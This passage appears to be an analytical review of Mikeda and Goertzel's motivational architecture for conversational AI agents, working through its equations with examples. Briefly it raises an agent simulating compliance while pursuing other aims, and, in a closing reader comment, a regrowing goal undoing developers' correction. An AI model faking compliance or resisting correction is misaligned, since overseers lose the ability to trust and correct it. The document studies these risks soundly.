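Mikeda and Goertzel define *n* as the deficit, or the size of the shortfall, but the equation then makes the urge weaken as the shortfall grows, when it should strengthen. If an agent has a target of 0.8 for affiliation and has all the affiliation it needs, the deficit is 0, so the gap in the equation is 0.8 and the urge is 0.95 (with *ω* at 1). If its level drops to 0.1, the deficit is 0.7, the gap is 0.1 and the urge is only 0.02. Setting the target deficit to zero doesn't help, because the gap then becomes more negative as the shortfall grows.

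If *n* is the current level instead, the equation gives sensible results. A level of 0.8 leaves no gap, and a level of 0.1 leaves a gap of 0.7 and an urge of 0.88. In Mikeda and Goertzel's example, the values of three needs rise after a successful conversation. This supports reading *n* as a level, since a rise is an improvement only if the values measure levels. The mistake is easy to fix, but a programmer who followed the definition literally would get the wrong urges and therefore the wrong arousal, which the agent computes from them.

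### Six modulators and ten stages

The modulators come from Bach's work and partly match the four in the 2011 design. Arousal corresponds to activation, resolution level keeps its name, and focus replaces the selection threshold and most of the securing rate.

| Modulator | What it regulates | What the agent computes it from |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | How pleasant or unpleasant the agent's thinking is in tone | Balance of pleasure and pain signals from the needs |
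| Arousal | Speed of processing and readiness to act | Sum of the urges |
| Dominance | Tendency to approach or avoid | Expected reward and current competence |
| Resolution level | Detail versus speed | Overall urge minus urgency |
| Focus | How firmly the agent sticks to its active goals, and how confident it must be to assert something | Strength and urgency of the leading goal |
| Exteroception | Attention to the user versus reflection | Share of needs that something outside the agent could satisfy |

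Unlike the 2011 paper, this table at least specifies what goes into each modulator, although the exact formulas are still missing.

Mikeda and Goertzel divide each cycle into ten stages. They illustrate them with CompanionAgent, which guides people through meditation and reflection, as Sophia did in the Loving AI experiments. In their example, a student opens a session in distress:

1. **Perception.** The agent picks out the signs of distress and recalls recent sessions.
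2. **Need estimation.** Nurturing, affinity and competence become pressing, while legitimacy is fine.
3. **Modulation.** Arousal, resolution level and exteroception rise. Dominance and focus are moderate.
4. **Feeling.** The agent labels this combination "concern".
5. **Appraisal.** It tags the situation as distress and as an emotional opening.
6. **Candidate generation.** It lists possible actions, such as empathizing, guiding a breath or staying silent.
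7. **Scoring and selection.** A quick evaluation favors empathizing. A slower one favors empathizing and then guiding a breath, and the agent chooses that.
8. **Execution.** It carries out the chosen action.
9. **Outcome evaluation and learning.** The student responds well, so the agent becomes more inclined to do the same in similar situations.
10. **Governor blending.** The agent's motivational state moves part of the way toward its new values.

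Modulation comes before appraisal so that an agent can interpret the same remark differently depending on its state. But this order changes the meaning of Ψ. In MetaMo, Ψ was one half of a cycle that turned one motivational state into the next. Here it takes the modulators as given and produces a description of the situation. The contraction condition therefore doesn't carry over automatically, and Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they haven't completed the mathematical connection.

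The feeling in stage 4 may have no effect on the choice. Mikeda and Goertzel write that feelings "pre-configure" the decision, but elsewhere they describe a feeling as a readout that updates nothing directly, and none of their later equations uses it. Deleting the word "concern" would leave the action unchanged in the equations, because the underlying needs and modulators would remain. By contrast, learning does use the result of stage 9, which compares what happened to the needs with what the agent expected. The pleasure signal in the 2011 design made a similar comparison, but learning did not use it.

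### Scoring an action

The slower evaluation in stage 7 gives each candidate action a score:

score = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × (Πⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ)^(1/*p*ᵢ) × Πₖ (1 − *D*ᵢₖ)

For each goal *i*, the agent takes the geometric mean of the *p* considerations in favor of the action (*C*), reduces it for every discouragement (*D*) and multiplies it by the goal's weight (*w*). It then adds up the results for all the goals.

Suppose there is one goal with a weight of 1, and an action has considerations of 0.9 and 0.4. Their geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, slightly less than the ordinary average of 0.65. If one consideration were 0, the geometric mean would be 0 however high the other was. Adding a discouragement of 0.9 multiplies the score by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which lowers it from 0.6 to 0.06.

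Mikeda and Goertzel say that discouragements give strong objections, especially about legitimacy or safety, a force like that of a veto. This works within a single goal. With several goals, an objection reduces only the goal to which it belongs, and the others can outvote it. In this invented example, a user asks CompanionAgent how much of a medicine to take, and both goals have a weight of 1:

| Action | Nurturing | Legitimacy | Total |
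|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a dose | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Suggest asking a pharmacist | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The agent recommends a dose, even though the objection has cut the legitimacy score to almost zero. If the programmer attached the same discouragement to both goals, the total for recommending a dose would be 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14, and the agent would suggest asking the pharmacist. For a real veto, the programmer must either make every serious objection count against every goal or add a separate rule that removes forbidden actions before scoring.

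Mikeda and Goertzel don't explain what sets the weights, so it is also unclear how much the agent's needs influence the score. If *w* rises with an urge, as a rule's weight did in the older selector, an agent that urgently needs to reduce uncertainty will favor questions. If the weights are constants, the programmer ranks the goals, though the needs can still affect which candidates the agent considers and how it appraises them.

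A language model helps propose the candidate actions, so it has some influence over what the agent can choose. Once the agent has chosen an action such as "empathize", something has to turn it into sentences. The needs might determine only that the agent sympathizes with the student, with the language model determining what it says.

### Arousal and the choice between fast and slow

The quick evaluation in stage 7 favors whatever serves the most pressing need. The agent blends it with the slower one:

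preference = *λ* × fast preference + (1 − *λ*) × slow preference

*λ* = *σ*(*α* × urgency + *β* × arousal − *γ* × need for resolution)

The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The need for resolution rises when the situation is ambiguous, uncertain or carries a legitimacy risk. This need is separate from the resolution level in the list of modulators.

Mikeda and Goertzel hold that needs determine what the agent pursues and modulators determine how. An example involving arousal, which is a modulator, can test this division. Suppose a user sends an upset and confusing message. The fast evaluation rates empathizing at 0.7 and asking a clarifying question at 0.3, because affiliation is the most pressing need. The slow evaluation rates the question at 0.8 and empathizing at 0.2, because asking would reduce uncertainty and make the agent more competent. In this example, *α*,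 *β* and *γ* are 2, urgency is 0.5 and the need for resolution is 0.6.

| Arousal | *λ* | Empathize | Ask a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.475 | **0.525** |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | **0.62** | 0.38 |

The calm agent asks the question and the aroused one empathizes, although they have the same needs, goals and user. Arousal has changed which need the agent serves. Mikeda and Goertzel's more careful wording, that modulators don't "directly rewrite goals", is still correct, because both goals keep their strength. But "how" an agent decides can't be separated cleanly from what it decides to do. Focus also makes the two hard to separate, since it affects how long a goal stays active.

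If a program followed the equations, changing arousal alone would change this choice, so arousal would count as governing it. An experimenter would have to set arousal artificially, though, because in normal operation it can't rise unless some urge does.

A person might one day set an agent's arousal from outside. *Motivation System Analysis*, an undated report from a brain-computer interface project, examines which Psi parameters brain signals could control in AI systems such as Hyperon. It rates control of arousal as practical with existing devices, but direct control of resolution level or the selection threshold as still out of reach. The report offers hypotheses and describes no working connection to an agent. In Mikeda and Goertzel's design, such a connection would give the user some control over which action the agent chose, and arousal would no longer reflect only the agent's own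 urges.

### The governor, and what remains to be built

At the end of each cycle, the governor limits how far the motivational state can move:

new state = (1 − *α*) × old state + *α* × proposed state

*α* = *α*₀ × (1 − individuation) + *β*₀ × transcendence

This *α* is not the one in the formula for *λ*. With *α*₀ at 0.3 and *β*₀ at 0.2, an agent with individuation at 0.9 and transcendence at 0.1 has an *α* of 0.05. If the cycle's proposed update would raise a goal's strength from 0.2 to 0.8, the strength rises only to 0.23. With the two overgoals' values swapped, *α* is 0.45 and the strength rises to 0.47.

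The governor slows change but doesn't ensure contraction. Suppose the rest of the cycle multiplies any difference between two states by 1.5. With *α* fixed at 0.2, the difference after blending is 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1 times the old one. The agent would still be unstable, although the difference would grow by 10% per cycle instead of 50%.

The governor as written may also have little effect on the modulators. The modulation equation computes them from the current needs, the urges and the agent's models of itself and the user, and doesn't use the modulators' previous values. The next turn would therefore overwrite a smoothed level of arousal unless the programmer added a term to carry it over.

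Mikeda and Goertzel present the paper as an architectural synthesis, "not as a fully validated mathematical theory or a complete implemented system". They report no experiments, and their conversations with CompanionAgent and a second agent, ResearchAgent, are imagined. They haven't settled which modulators to include, how to generate candidates, or how to represent values and legitimacy. They also worry that an agent could learn to simulate compliance while pursuing something else, so they propose keeping records of its states and actions that people could check.

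To avoid "a grand unified motivational system that never becomes operational", they recommend building the system in stages, starting with the stored state and a basic conversation loop, then adding needs and modulators, then feelings and appraisal, then the choice of actions, and finally learning.

### OmegaClaw and goals that return

Mikeda and Goertzel want to run their 2026 motivational design on a modular platform and cite OmegaClaw, an agent framework for Hyperon. Unlike their design, OmegaClaw is available as working software. ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw-Core* describes a core of about 200 lines of MeTTa that works with a large language model, by default one of Anthropic's Claude models. The agent runs in a continuous loop, manages its own goals and can talk with people on Telegram. But the description doesn't mention demands, urges or modulators, so a running OmegaClaw agent is not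 evidence that the motivational design runs.

Goertzel's *Goals That Grow Back*, a post from the AGI-26 conference in July 2026, describes OmegaClaw agents that pursue and revise their own goals. He doesn't mention OpenPsi or MetaMo, but he extends the idea of contraction to cover damage an agent suffers as well as changes it chooses. He proposes deleting the stored statement of a goal to test whether the agent's memories and reasoning rebuild it. In his sense, an agent possesses a goal if the goal comes back and regains control over behavior, and the agent fails the test if only the words return.

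Goertzel also argues that many small changes are safe only if repair keeps up with them. Suppose each change moves an agent 0.10 further from its goal, and repair then removes half of the total distance. The distance after repair never exceeds 0.10, no matter how many changes there are. If repair instead removes a fixed 0.08 each time, the agent drifts by 0.02 per change and is 1.0 away after 50 changes.

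OpenPsi has lacked a test like this, in which an experimenter interferes with a motive and observes what the agent does. The test still wouldn't show that a changing need governs the agent, since a goal could grow back reliably without ever varying in strength. Goertzel says his group can run such tests now and that the experiments "will be done soon", but the post contains no measurements. He thinks OmegaClaw agents can possess goals because a goal they pursue spreads through their long-term memory, which then guides their actions.

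A reader pointed out in a comment under the post that Goertzel's measure shows how far the agent has moved from its present goal, but not whether the move was damage or a justified correction. If developers discovered that an agent's idea of helpfulness was harmful and changed it, a goal that grew back well might undo the correction.
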